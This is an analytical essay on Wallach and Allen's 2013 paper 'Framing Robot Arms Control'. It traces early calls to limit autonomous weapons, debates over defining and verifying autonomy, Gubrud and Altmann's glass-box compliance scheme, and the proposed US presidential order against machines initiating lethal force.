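# Wallach and Allen's "Framing Robot Arms Control" (2013) and the problem of limiting autonomous weapons

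## Armed robots and the first calls for limits, up to 2012

"Framing Robot Arms Control" is a paper by Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale University, and Colin Allen, a philosopher then at Indiana University. It appeared in 2013 in a special issue of the journal *Ethics and Information Technology* on armed military robots. Wallach and Allen hold that no machine should make the decision to initiate lethal force. They also think that states would struggle to define autonomy for a treaty against such machines, and that inspectors would struggle to verify what a given robot can do. So they propose starting with a smaller step, an order in which the president of the United States would limit what American autonomous weapons may do. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues (2013) report in the issue's editorial, *Armed military robots*, that Wallach and Allen concede the plan centres on one country and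 may not by itself stop anyone from building the weapons.

### Autonomy, arms control and the law of war

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most military robots do not meet that definition. The Predator, the American drone that made armed robots familiar, is uncrewed but not autonomous, because operators on the ground choose the target and fire the missile. Specialists describe the human's role in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and attacking. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire until someone approves that particular attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while someone watches and can call it off. Such a weapon already counts as autonomous, since the attack goes ahead unless that person intervenes. With humans out of the loop, nobody has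 any part in the attack once the weapon is running.

Jessica Hahne reported in Yale Scientific's *Restricting the Robotic Arms Race* (2014) that the US Air Force had switched from "in the loop" to "on the loop" when describing its future weapons. Wallach thought humans would have less control than the new phrase implied. "It's dubious to think that a human can always react in time," he remarked in Gizmodo's *The case against autonomous killing machines*. The Gizmodo writer added that roles can be unclear even when a human is nominally in charge. After a system called REDOWL points out enemy snipers to soldiers, it is not obvious whether the system is in the soldiers' loop or the soldiers are in the system's loop.

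It is also unclear which weapons belong in the category. Hahne wrote that no military had yet developed or deployed a fully autonomous killing machine, and in the next paragraph described Israel's Harpy, an aircraft that patrols an area on its own and attacks when it detects hostile radar signals. This looks much like selecting and attacking a target without a human, at least if a radar set counts as a target. Scholars were still working on the term in November 2026, when *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) offered a framework for matching definitions to their purposes.

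Arms control means agreed limits on making, possessing, deploying or using weapons. The classic agreements limit things inspectors can count or measure. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe capped the number of tanks and artillery pieces. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and let each side send inspectors to the other's bases. START, signed in 1991, limited the payload of each side's ballistic missiles, among other things. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit.

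Agreements also differ in how early they apply. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) distinguish treaties that try to deny states the underlying technology, such as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from those that ban the development, production and stockpiling of a weapon but leave the technology available. A treaty on armed robots could only be of the second kind, because nobody proposes to deny states computer vision or self-steering vehicles, which have many civilian uses.

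International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, instead governs how people fight, whatever weapons they use. Two of its rules, both explained by an arms specialist quoted by Common Dreams, matter most for autonomous weapons. Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Proportionality is harder for a machine because it requires a value judgment as well as correct identification. Hahne gives the example of a drone operator who sees that the target is near a funeral gathering, decides that too many civilians would die, and holds fire. Neither rule explicitly requires a human to make these judgments. Much of the later argument is about whether the law already implies that requirement or whether it needs to be added.

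### Sparrow's case, Sheffield and Berlin

By the late 2000s the United States was flying armed Predators over Iraq, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and an operator could complete a combat tour without leaving Nevada. Autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets by themselves, were still mostly at the planning stage, but the plans were public. Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recall that such weapons had appeared since the early 2000s in the "roadmaps", or long-range development plans, of all the US forces, while governments had held no international discussion of them. Hahne describes two later prototypes. The US Navy's X-47B could land on an aircraft carrier under the direction of its onboard computers, and Britain's Taranis was built to find and strike targets on another continent. Both had two weapons bays, but the Navy said that it did not intend to use the X-47B in combat, and the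 British defence ministry said that Taranis would have human operators.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made one of the first sustained cases for arms control of such machines in *Predators or Plowshares?* (2009). He worried that each state has good reason to pursue the military advantage they offer, but that all states may end up worse off than if none had started. He did not deny that the weapons were useful, or even that they might make some fighting more ethical, since live surveillance can make force more discriminating.

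Sparrow also rejected the popular argument that killing from a console is too easy. He replied that shelling a town from a battleship, or bombing an area from a B-52, hardly involves more contact with the victims, and that people who tolerate those methods cannot base a case for arms control on distance alone.

His own case rested on the risk of war. Fighting does less political damage to a government that expects to lose machines rather than soldiers. Drones that can stay up for very long periods would let a state keep an armed force permanently just outside a rival's airspace or territorial waters. The rival would have very little time to work out whether an attack had begun, and would be under pressure to mobilise early, perhaps by mistake. Rivals would also send machines to shadow each other's machines, and an accident during any of these encounters could grow into a conflict.

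Sparrow expected all this to get worse because he thought weapons would become fully autonomous, whatever military spokespeople promised. The radio and satellite links that let a human control a drone are an obvious target, so a drone that can keep fighting without them is more valuable. Human control also slows a weapon's reactions. Once uncrewed weapons reliably beat crewed ones, a state at war must field autonomous systems or accept a severe disadvantage. A machine's decision to open fire could then start a war that nobody intended.

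His proposals were quite traditional. States should first try to limit the range of robotic weapons and the length of their missions. That might fail, because range and endurance are much of the weapons' appeal, in which case states should forbid deploying them in peacetime within a certain distance of other countries. At the very least, states should limit the destructive power of long-range systems. He called resistance to autonomy itself "more controversial" and proposed no mechanism for it, saying only that everyone concerned should start thinking.

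Sparrow's account of the obstacles explains that gap. Much of the relevant research has both civilian and military uses. A university team that teaches robots to play football, for example, is also working on problems that armies care about. A robot's abilities also depend as much on its programming as on its parts, so two machines with the same engines, sensors and guns may have very different capacities. Engineers can develop new software in simulation, without touching the weapon, and then transform the weapon with an update. An inspector can measure a fuel tank but has no comparable way to check whether a machine needs permission to fire. The measures that Sparrow could specify were therefore the ones that did least to limit autonomy, and Wallach and Allen later faced the same difficulty.

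Sparrow also acknowledged that the United States had little incentive to negotiate because it was so far ahead in military technology. He thought this might change only over two or three decades, as China, Russia and others caught up.

In September 2009, Sparrow and three other academics who had been reading one another's papers founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). The others were Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield; Jürgen Altmann, a physicist and peace researcher in Dortmund; and Peter Asaro, a philosopher in New York. They met in Sheffield, with one of them taking part electronically. Within weeks, a blog that shares its name with Wallach and Allen's book on machine morality reported the news. *Is an International Treaty needed to limit robotic weaponry?* (2009) singled out the committee's fear that armies would gradually weaken the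 principle of keeping a "man in the loop".

In its founding statement, which Altmann, Asaro and colleagues reprint, the committee called on the international community to urgently begin discussing an arms control regime, and listed what the discussion should cover. The list began with Sparrow's worry that the weapons could lower the threshold of armed conflict. It went on to a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, on the ground that machines should not be allowed to decide to kill people. For remotely controlled weapons, the founders wanted limits on range, armament and deployment in postures that threaten other states. They also wanted to keep nuclear weapons off all uncrewed systems and robot weapons out of space. The list thus combined a moral prohibition on one kind of decision with traditional military limits on machines that humans still control.

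A year later, from 20 to 22 September 2010, the committee held a workshop in Berlin. The German Foundation for Peace Research (Bundesstiftung Friedensforschung), which helped to pay for it, described the aim in *Arms Control for Robots* as a first systematic study of possible arms control for armed robots. The participants wrote a longer statement, excerpted in *Call to Establish an Arms Control Regime for Robots* (2010), in which they said they believed that the weapons' long-term risks outweighed any short-term benefits. They called it unacceptable for machines to "control, determine, or decide upon" the use of force, and they wanted at least one human to be personally responsible and legally accountable for every such decision.

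Mark Gubrud, who presented the first version, later explained the thinking behind it in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay on ICRAC's website. He had hoped that the sentence "machines shall not decide to kill" could be the core of a whole convention, because almost everyone who considered the idea of machines deciding to kill found it abhorrent.

There was less agreement on the rest. Twenty-one participants signed the statement after a majority vote. The preamble to ICRAC's *Mission Statement* records disagreement about the text and the underlying ethics, policy and political strategy, and adds that some participants could not vote because of the institutions they worked for. Governments were unlikely to find it easier to agree on a text than people who had travelled to Berlin to discuss limits on armed robots.

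Reactions outside the meeting were mixed. Lewis Page of The Register (2010) wrote that nobody serious had paid Sharkey's fears any attention. Brookings' *Military Robotics and Ethics* lists an arms control meeting "forlornly trying" to ban armed autonomous robots, very likely the Berlin one, among recent events that sound like science fiction. The New York Times took the subject more seriously that November. ICRAC (2010) reproduced the newspaper's example of a gun designed to work without humans, which could shoot an attacker before any soldier had considered the subtler facts of the situation.

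### The authors and the special issue

Wallach was among those invited to Berlin. He had founded two computer consulting companies before he turned to ethics, and since 2005 he had chaired a working group on technology and ethics at Yale's bioethics center. Allen was known for his work on the philosophy of animal minds. The two had published together since the mid-2000s on how to build machines that take moral considerations into account, which led to their book *Moral machines* (2009). Unlike the committee's founders Sparrow and Altmann, who started from questions of war and peace, Wallach and Allen had spent years working on machine morality, the project that defenders of robot soldiers, above all the roboticist Ronald Arkin, were counting on. Their doubts are therefore harder to attribute to a dislike of the technology.

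The idea of a presidential order came to Wallach in 2012. He told Hahne that he was changing planes at Reagan Airport, on his way home from a conference on directed energy weapons at Arizona State University, when he looked across the river at the Capitol and thought the White House would be a good place to start. The proposal began to circulate that February. Wallach also told Hahne that the United States was unlikely to join any campaign in which it had not had an early say, which fairly directly addresses Sparrow's pessimism about American incentives.

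Others were also moving towards a treaty. Human Rights Watch approached the committee that February. In March, Matthew Bolton, Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes of the British group Article 36 published a call to ban autonomous armed robots. CNAS's bibliography of the field, *The Ethical Autonomy Project*, lists it among the early entries. In October, several organisations met in New York and agreed to campaign for a ban.

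Allen's publication list dates "Framing Robot Arms Control" to 2013 (volume 15, issue 2, pages 125 to 135), while Hahne cites it as 2012. Its permanent identifier, 10.1007/s10676-012-9303-0, contains the year 2012, whereas that of the issue's editorial contains 2013, so the journal had very probably accepted the paper by the end of 2012. The identifier includes no month, so it does not show whether Wallach and Allen finished before or after November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published its report against "killer robots" and the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons. The proposal itself predates both by nine months.

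The special issue grew out of the Berlin workshop, where the committee's members decided that an information ethics journal would reach readers new to the subject. The four founders edited the issue, and their editorial went online on 20 June 2013. Two of the papers deal with existing technology. Nicholas Maradin examines the science-fiction imagery in US Air Force advertisements, and Mark Coeckelbergh asks whether drone video morally distances operators from their targets or leads them to see the enemy as a person again. Two others concern future technology. Thomas Hellström argues that people may one day have to share responsibility for a robot's killings with the robot, and Ryan Tonkens argues that designers should either make autonomous robots pacifists or not build them.

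Altmann's own contribution, "Arms Control for Armed Uninhabited Vehicles", is the closest to Wallach and Allen's. Like them, he wants humanitarian law to include the principle that a human always takes part in the decision to release a weapon. But he would prefer a complete ban on new armed uncrewed vehicles, including those that humans steer by remote control. He argues that even the leading military powers might accept such a ban if they took a long enough view of their interests. He concedes that they probably won't in the short or medium term, and proposes narrower rules for remotely controlled weapons as a fallback.

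The wider ban, which also covers remote control, is easier to verify, as ICRAC (2018) explained in a later working paper. Inspectors could check it on site without much trouble, because most uncrewed vehicles have no room for a crew and look different from crewed ones. If a treaty allows remote control and forbids only the autonomous decision to fire, the permitted and forbidden machines may look exactly alike. But Altmann's ban would have required states to forgo every new armed uncrewed vehicle. Wallach and Allen asked for much less, and had to find a way around the problem of verification.

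## The paper's argument: moral machines, definitions and verification

In *Moral Machines*, Wallach and Allen use the American power blackout of 2003 to show that software was already making consequential decisions without supervision. During the blackout, software at the power plants began shutting them down and left people almost no time to intervene. Allen explained the book's purpose in an interview in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (Dabringer 2010), a collection published by the Austrian defence ministry. He said that most machines that make harmful decisions have no means of taking the harm into account, and that he and Wallach wanted to know how to improve them.

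According to Altmann and colleagues, "Framing Robot Arms Control" draws on the book to argue that building a machine that can act ethically in a military role is harder than its advocates seem to acknowledge. The paper then warns that states may deploy lethal robots anyway, and explains why a blanket ban would be difficult.

### Autonomy and moral sensitivity

The book places machines along two dimensions. Autonomy is the extent to which a machine operates without human oversight, in open surroundings and with many options. Sensitivity to moral considerations is a machine's capacity to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and choose accordingly. A machine can have one without the other. An autopilot has considerable autonomy but practically no moral sensitivity. A program that advises doctors on whether to accept a patient's refusal of treatment has some sensitivity but no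 autonomy, because the doctors decide.

Wallach and Allen distinguish three levels along these dimensions, though Allen warned that the boundaries are not sharp. At the lowest level, operational morality, the designers have made the moral decisions in advance. This can work when a machine has few options and its designers can foresee the situations it will face. A system that approves card payments has operational morality. So does a sentry gun that fires at anyone beyond a fence, if its designers assumed that only enemies would be there.

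Functional morality requires some moral reasoning in the machine itself, because the designers can no longer foresee every case. The roboticist George Bekey, interviewed in the same collection, imagined a robot under orders to destroy a house full of enemy soldiers. Its sensors also detect children inside, and its rules require it both to obey its commander and to avoid civilian deaths. Bekey expected that a computer of the time would lock up.

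Full moral agency is the human level, and no machine had reached it. Allen did not rule it out. He said he would be very surprised if his grandchildren or great-grandchildren were not surrounded by robots that could do anything a person can. He worried about the nearer future, in which autonomy was growing while few researchers worked on moral sensitivity. He also thought people could easily overestimate that sensitivity. Kismet, a robot built at MIT, could respond to a sad face by looking sad, and a person might assume it understood much more than it did.

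A reviewer of the book called its stress on autonomy tendentious, and thought it drew attention away from other ways of handling powerful technology. Murphy and Woods (2009) offer one such alternative in *Beyond Asimov*. They also use the phrase "operational morality", but they mean the links between a robot's actions and the decisions of the people who build, buy and deploy it. They argue that those links matter however autonomous robots become. Wallach was close to this view by May 2013, when he reproduced a set of rules under which designers and users remain answerable for a machine's foreseeable effects in *Engineering for Responsibility* (Wallach, 2013), the slides for a talk in Arizona.

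### Arkin's robot soldiers

The best-known advocate of moral machines in war was Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expected robots to behave better than soldiers, though not perfectly. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure of a target. It may have better sensors, including radar that penetrates walls, and it can combine information from many sources faster than a person. It has no fear or anger, and it need not be prone to "scenario fulfilment", the human tendency under stress to fit new information to what one already expects. Arkin cited this tendency as a probable factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their violations, and its presence might deter some violations.

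His evidence about soldiers came from a survey of American troops in Iraq by the Army Surgeon General's office. About 10% of soldiers and marines reported mistreating noncombatants, such as by hitting or kicking them or damaging their property without need. Some 17% agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and well over a third of both would have allowed torture in some circumstances. Some 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat people.

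These figures show that human performance is a low standard in some respects. But most of them concern cruelty, contempt and loyalty to comrades, which a robot would lack anyway. They don't measure how well a machine can tell a farmer from a fighter. One of the survey's less quoted findings is a problem for Arkin's argument. Although they had received ethical training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines said they had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond. A robot would face such situations too, and its lack of anger would not help.

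Arkin's technical answer was the "ethical governor", a program that checks each proposed attack before the weapon fires. He summarised it in a chapter for the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017). The governor first applies prohibitions taken from humanitarian law and the rules of engagement, the military's instructions on when troops may use force. It then checks for an obligation set by a human commander. The robot holds fire if the attack would break a prohibition or if there is no such obligation. A separate component can revise the constraints after a violation.

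Allen thought this design was considerably similar to the one he and Wallach favoured, but with the important difference that Arkin treated the rules of war as known and fixed, with no need for interpretation. Allen thought this was possible only because Arkin confined himself to a well-defined battlefield and identifiable hostile forces. Elsewhere it is hard to write rules specific enough to apply without ambiguity, and a machine may be unable to gather and process all the information needed to apply them. Wallach and Allen therefore wanted to combine explicit principles with trained responses, and to have the machine review the results and correct itself. Allen admitted that this was a very hard problem and that at this point the project was perhaps becoming science fiction.

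### The framing problems

In his Arizona slides, Wallach divides the difficulty of building moral machines into two "hard problems". One is implementing the norms or procedures a machine would use to make moral judgments, and Arkin's governor is an attempt at that. The other is a group of "framing problems" about how the machine establishes what it is judging.

Suppose a sentry gun's camera picks up a shape moving towards a border fence at night. The software must first recognise that the situation is morally significant, which it would not be if the shape were a deer. It must then separate essential from inessential information. A long object in the figure's hand might be a rifle or a hoe, and a raised arm might matter more than either. The software must estimate whether it has enough information or should wait for more. It also needs whatever abilities a valid judgment requires, such as,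 in Wallach's example, telling a combatant from a noncombatant. Finally, it must recognise when it has considered everything necessary and can stop.

The governor does little to solve these problems. A rule against shooting civilians protects the person at the fence only if another part of the system has correctly classified that person as a civilian. If the classification is wrong, the governor can apply the law correctly and still allow the gun to fire.

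Enemies will also try to cause wrong classifications. Briggs, in *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind*, argued that research on machine ethics had mostly given machines well-formed moral problems to solve. Briggs used a deliberately simple task to show that, because people can be deceptive, a machine would need sophisticated cognitive abilities just to avoid acting unethically. At the fence, an attacker might pretend to surrender, or send a civilian ahead to learn what makes the gun fire.

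Arkin conceded much of this. His list of "daunting problems" includes turning international law into something a machine can use and telling combatants from noncombatants, and he wrote that it was too early to know whether the venture would succeed. In 2017 he still thought battlefield use was probably a decade or two away. Sharkey (2009) objected in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* that robots could neither discriminate between combatants and civilians nor ensure a proportionate response. Their disagreement was therefore largely about what robots would be able to do in the future.

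*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) raises a more ambitious objection. It uses variants of the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle about whom to save from a runaway tram, to construct cases in which a machine provably cannot meet the standards set for it. But Arkin never promised a machine that would succeed in every case, and a person may do no better in those cases.

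Wallach and Allen's claim that the task is harder than advocates allow is more modest than these objections, and it still holds after Arkin's concessions. It is a reason not to plan forces around moral machines that nobody has built, but it cannot by itself support a permanent ban because it does not show that the task is impossible. In his slides, Wallach raises the effect of Arkin's ideas on military policy and calls for a neutral party to monitor what such machines are likely to be able to do.

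### Why states may not wait

Altmann and colleagues report that Wallach and Allen feared states might not wait for engineers to solve the difficult problem of building moral machines. States might instead accept the risk of unethical behaviour for the military advantages they expected from the weapons.

Wallach's slides list some of those advantages: attacking remotely, reducing casualties among a state's own troops, lowering manpower costs and projecting force with fewer people. They also include less collateral damage through greater precision, so he did not regard the military case as purely cynical. Arkin added Sparrow's two reasons, vulnerable communications and slow human decisions. In *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers* (2012), the law professors Anderson and Waxman also expected the pace of combat and the pressure to protect personnel to drive adoption.

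None of these reasons depends on solving the framing problems. Allen gave the example of soldiers outside a cave who may find it attractive to send in a robot "with authorization to kill anything that moves". He was encouraged that some officers took the ethics seriously and that the US Army and Navy were funding research into it, but he still expected missteps. Wallach also doubted that every buyer would be as careful as the United States, since other governments and armed groups might leave out the constraints that American programmers would include.

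With this part of the argument, the case for limits depends less on any forecast about artificial intelligence. A gun that shoots whatever moves is easier to build than one that can recognise surrender, and a commander may prefer the simpler gun for some purposes.

### What would a ban forbid?

The SGR-A1 sentry gun illustrates both of the paper's obstacles to a blanket ban, defining autonomy and verifying what robots can do. It was developed by Samsung Techwin, a South Korean company that Wallach names on his slide of military advantages. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* lists the gun among systems developed to make the human redundant in the control loop.

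A gun of this type could have three settings that all use the same barrel, camera and motors. On the first, it finds and tracks a person but waits for a guard to approve each shot. On the second, it announces a target and fires after ten seconds unless the guard stops it. On the third, it fires with nobody watching.

By the usual definition, the second and third settings are autonomous and the first is not. But even the first raises a problem that Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, found in the Pentagon's directive of November 2012. The directive allows a "semi-autonomous" weapon to point out potential targets as long as a human operator selects among them, but it does not make clear what counts as selecting. The guard might have to move a cursor onto the figure, or it might be enough to say "Go" if only one figure is on the screen. A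 guard who says "Go" whenever the software outlines a person approves every shot but may not be selecting any of the targets.

The third setting looks simpler, and it fits Arkin's own definition because the gun attacks without a human initiating or confirming the shot. But he added that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level", because a commander gave the machine its mission. He also noted that philosophers use "autonomy" to mean free will and moral agency, and no sentry gun is autonomous in that sense. By July 2012 the terminology had become so confused that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended abandoning the debate over levels of autonomy.

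A ban could also cover old weapons that nobody proposing one has in mind. A landmine, for example, explodes when someone steps on it, without a human deciding to attack. Gubrud and Altmann suggested that a treaty could list mines, proximity fuses and heat-seeking missiles as merely "automatic" and exclude them. They would also permit some defences against incoming missiles and shells, where people cannot react in time, provided that a human supervises. They would never permit a machine to engage human targets autonomously, so the sentry gun would not be exempt.

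That is a workable way to write a treaty. But the line between automatic and autonomous then depends on how complicated a machine is, and complexity grows gradually. In the Hoover Institution version of their essay, Anderson and Waxman expected lethal autonomy to arrive "one small step at a time". A gun might first get better tracking, then a list of suggested targets, then a default to fire if the guard does not answer. A government could defend each change as a minor improvement to an existing weapon.

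Autonomy in weapons remained difficult to define after the paper was published. Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, complained that nobody had yet offered a coherent definition for use in the law of armed conflict, and proposed one. Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, thought the difficulty largely explained why the ethical literature was so vexed. A definition has to cover what people find exciting or alarming about the weapons without settling the ethical dispute in advance.

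Gubrud (2015) replied that the main problem was preventing the loss of human control, not agreeing on definitions. He was right that negotiators can stipulate a boundary, even a slightly arbitrary one. But if a treaty requires human control, they must still decide whether a guard who says "Go" is exercising it. The difficulty of defining terms makes a ban harder to write, but not impossible.

### The inspector and the sentry gun

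Verification is the more serious obstacle because, as Sparrow had pointed out, these weapons depend on software. Suppose states agree to allow only the first setting, and an inspector visits a border post. The inspector can count the guns and watch a guard approve a practice shot, but cannot tell from either whether the software also contains the third setting.

Gubrud and Altmann, two technically minded supporters of a ban, agreed with Wallach and Allen on the problem of verifying software. They called it "virtually impossible" to verify that software contains no autonomous option, and expected states to find the attempt far too intrusive. If a semi-autonomous weapon can already find, track and prioritise targets, they wrote, converting it to full autonomy "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Adding those abilities to a remotely controlled vehicle with good sensors and a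 general-purpose computer might in time require only new software.

They proposed instead to verify that a human had ordered each firing of a permitted weapon. The state would have to be able to show this afterwards. For the sentry gun, the system would work as follows.

The guard and the responsible commander each have an identity code, perhaps stored in a physical key that the gun needs to operate. When the guard selects a target and orders a shot, the console saves the video and data shown on the screen, the commands it received, the identity codes, and a video of the guard's hands on the controls. The data from just before and during the commands become the primary record of the attack. The state keeps this record, so it does not have to reveal its tactics or technology to anyone.

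A sealed device on the console then stores the time of the command, *t₁*, and a "hash" of the record *R*. The hash, *H(R)*, is a short code computed from all the data in *R*. Changing even one bit of *R* changes the hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the video. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its hardware and software would be open to examination. Inspectors from an international body would visit from time to time to check the boxes and collect the hashes and times.

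A second glass box on the gun detects the shot and records its time, *t₂*. Immediately after the shot, the console sends its hash and time stamp over the control link, and the box on the gun stores those too.

Suppose that the gun kills a farmer and the neighbouring country alleges that it fired by itself. The international body asks for the record, and the state hands over a file, *R′*. If *H(R′)* equals the stored *H(R)*, nobody has altered the record since the attack. If *t₁* is earlier than *t₂*, the order came before the shot, as it must have if it caused the shot. The console's hash in the gun's own box shows that the console and the gun were in communication at the time. If the gun's box recorded a shot with no matching order, the state has to account for the shot.

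This is much more than Wallach and Allen's verification problem might suggest. It could catch a state that used the third setting on a registered gun and later tried to invent a guard. It could also clear a state that was falsely accused, which gives governments their own reason to take part.

A hash can show that a record has not changed since the device sealed it, but not that the record was genuine to begin with. If a state fed the console a staged video and a computer-generated command before the shot, the glass box would seal them just as it would genuine ones. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a particular person issued a command, and claim only that their measures would make the trail hard to forge.

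A valid record also would not show that the guard had exercised judgment. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to distinguish combatants from noncombatants without relying on the machine's assessment, and to hold fire otherwise. The video might show that a guard had approved forty targets in a minute, but it would be less useful for detecting a guard who looked at the screen long enough to seem careful and always agreed with the software.

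The largest gap in verification is before an attack, because a gun with perfect records of human approval may still contain the third setting, ready for the first day of a war. The state could then disconnect the glass boxes or bring out guns it had never registered. Inspectors might eventually prove the violation, but the rival fears losing the war before they do, which gives it a reason to prepare the same setting in secret.

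Gubrud and Altmann answered that militarily powerful autonomous weapons would need extensive testing under autonomous control, and that a state would struggle to hide such a large programme. This is plausible for swarms of aircraft but less convincing for a gun on a post, which a state could test on an enclosed range. They also pointed out that states regularly respect some bans that have no compliance measures, such as those on expanding bullets and blinding lasers. But they accepted that some autonomous weapons, particularly those for attacking major weapon systems, could matter far more militarily. They considered their scheme sufficient for weapons that target people and nonstrategic military objects, and expected that strategic weapons might need stronger measures.

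Wallach and Allen's claim about verification therefore holds for what a robot can do, but is too pessimistic about what it has done. A treaty that bans possessing the autonomous option faces their objection. A treaty that requires a human decision for each attack can at least generate evidence, provided that states allow foreign inspectors at their consoles and cameras that record their operators. No government had agreed to either measure in 2013, and the presidential order that Wallach and Allen proposed did not require them.

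## The proposed presidential order and its reception, 2012 to July 2015

An executive order is a presidential directive to the executive branch, including the armed forces, and needs no vote of Congress. Wallach and Allen proposed one that, as Altmann and colleagues quote it, "clarifies limits on initiation of lethal activity" by the autonomous weapons that the United States will deploy. They suggested several wordings and discussed the advantages and disadvantages of each. Wallach's public versions show how much the wording matters.

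### The wording of the order

The proposal that Wallach circulated in February 2012 was never published. His later *Toward a Ban on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* gives the proposal's title as "Establishing limits on autonomous weapons capable of initiating lethal force". "Limits" suggests a policy for American weapons, which a president can set without any theory of international law. But Wallach's slides of May 2013 summarise the proposal as the stronger claim that systems which initiate lethal force on their own violate the law of armed conflict. In the interview with Gizmodo, he said the president could either simply ban the use of such weapons or go further and invoke international humanitarian law, which he called the "strong form" of his proposal.

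Wallach (2013), in *Terminating the Terminator*, published that January, chose the strong form of the order, in which President Obama would declare that a deliberate attack by fully autonomous weapons, with lethal or nonlethal force, violates the law of war. Wallach later cited his paper with Allen in support of such an order, so this wording was very probably among those they considered.

An order that only bans American use is easier to defend legally, but it does not restrict other states. The strong form of the order treats every state as already bound, a legal claim that critics can dispute.

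The January wording also changed which weapons the order would cover. It added nonlethal force, which brings in a robot armed with a Taser. However, the phrase "fully autonomous" may exclude the sentry gun that fires after ten seconds unless a guard stops it, since the guard can still intervene. Wallach also wrote that a responsible human must always be in the loop for any offensive strike that harms a person. The sentry gun does not meet that requirement, but a government could argue that a gun guarding a border is defensive, and so exempt like the automatic missile defences that the word "offensive" allows states to keep. Pentagon lawyers would therefore have faced some of the same problems of definition as treaty negotiators, though they could have settled them without other governments' agreement.

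### From declaration to principle

Wallach's plan depended on the president declaring that the prohibition already existed. The Fiscal Times' *Three Steps the U.S. Can Take to Stop Killer Robots* (2016) explains that nobody would then have to draft a new provision. Wallach expected NATO to "soon follow suit" after the declaration, and hoped that all nations would eventually agree on the principle that machines can never make life-and-death decisions. Governments could then argue about when a robotic weapon is still an extension of human will. This would reverse the order of a treaty conference, which would normally have to define the weapon before it could ban it.

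Altmann and colleagues explain that the plan, though focused on one country, could spare states an extremely difficult treaty negotiation if other nations followed and the principle took hold. Wallach told Gizmodo that the onus would then be on any state that broke the principle, and that other states would be justified in using force against that state, though not with autonomous weapons. He did not think a moral principle needed guaranteed compliance before it could be established.

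The Gizmodo article compares the intended effect to the illegality of blinding lasers and cluster bombs. Those are awkward examples for a plan meant to avoid treaties, because states banned both weapons by treaty, and the United States never joined the cluster bomb treaty.

### Evil in themselves

The strong form needs a reason why laws that do not mention robots already forbid them to attack. Wallach's reason was that such attacks are *mala in se* ("evils in themselves"), a term just war theory uses for acts such as rape and the use of biological weapons, which are wrong whatever military purpose they serve.

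In January 2013 Wallach argued that machines lack discrimination, empathy and the ability to weigh civilian deaths against military aims, and that nobody can hold a machine responsible. By May the justification had changed somewhat. According to the slides, the weapons are evil "not because they are machines" but because they are unpredictable, people cannot fully control them, and it is difficult or impossible to attribute responsibility for what they do.

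Wallach illustrated unpredictability with an accident in December 1999. A Global Hawk, an uncrewed American surveillance aircraft, had landed when its operators misunderstood what it was doing. It ran off the runway and its nose collapsed, causing $5.3 million in damage. Engineers often respond to such accidents by giving the machine more autonomy, but Wallach thought this could make its behaviour even harder for operators to anticipate. Testing would only partly help, because battlefields produce situations nobody has tested for. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the defence secretary had even approved new drones before testing was complete.

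Control depends partly on speed. Wallach told an audience in 2016 that robots can respond in milliseconds, while a person needs about a quarter of a second and often much longer, The Fiscal Times reported. Responsibility is harder to assign when behaviour is unpredictable. Suppose a sentry gun kills a farmer because two programs interact in a way that no test had revealed and nobody foresaw. Wallach's Arizona rules would not settle who is responsible, because they cover only foreseeable effects.

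These are serious objections to many weapons, but they apply more strongly to some than to others. Better testing can make a weapon more predictable, and an autonomous torpedo in an empty stretch of ocean raises fewer doubts than a gun in a town. Rape, by contrast, is wrong even when its effects are predictable. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, since nobody can control an epidemic. Wallach also accepted that robots might one day become moral actors, and said that people could then debate whether they were still machines. That preserves his principle only by no longer counting the better robots as machines. His three grounds therefore support prohibiting the weapons engineers were likely to build soon better than they support calling killing by machine evil in itself.

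In *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (April 2013), Anderson and Waxman cited Wallach's article when they rejected the *mala in se* argument. They warned that if a lethal decision by a machine were always evil, the principle would cause problems far beyond weapons, for example for driverless cars and robot surgery. In their view, the decision-maker's reliability matters morally, and whether it is a human or a machine is only the "package". They also thought it would be a mistake to give up a real reduction in harm just so that there was always an individual to blame, because the law of war can hold the state responsible.

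The comparison with cars is not very convincing. Someone can accept driverless cars, which kill people only by accident, and still object to delegating intentional killing. The point about performance is harder to answer. If a machine reliably killed fewer civilians than soldiers did, its unpredictability would not be much of a reason to prefer soldiers.

### Can one government's declaration make law?

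A rule can bind states without a treaty, as customary international law, if states generally follow it and do so because they believe the law requires it. An American order would be important evidence of one government's practice and belief, and declarations by NATO allies would add to it. But refraining from using weapons that nobody has yet is weak evidence of a practice. A state that consistently objected while the rule was forming could also claim an exemption, and the states most likely to object would be rivals that wanted the weapons.

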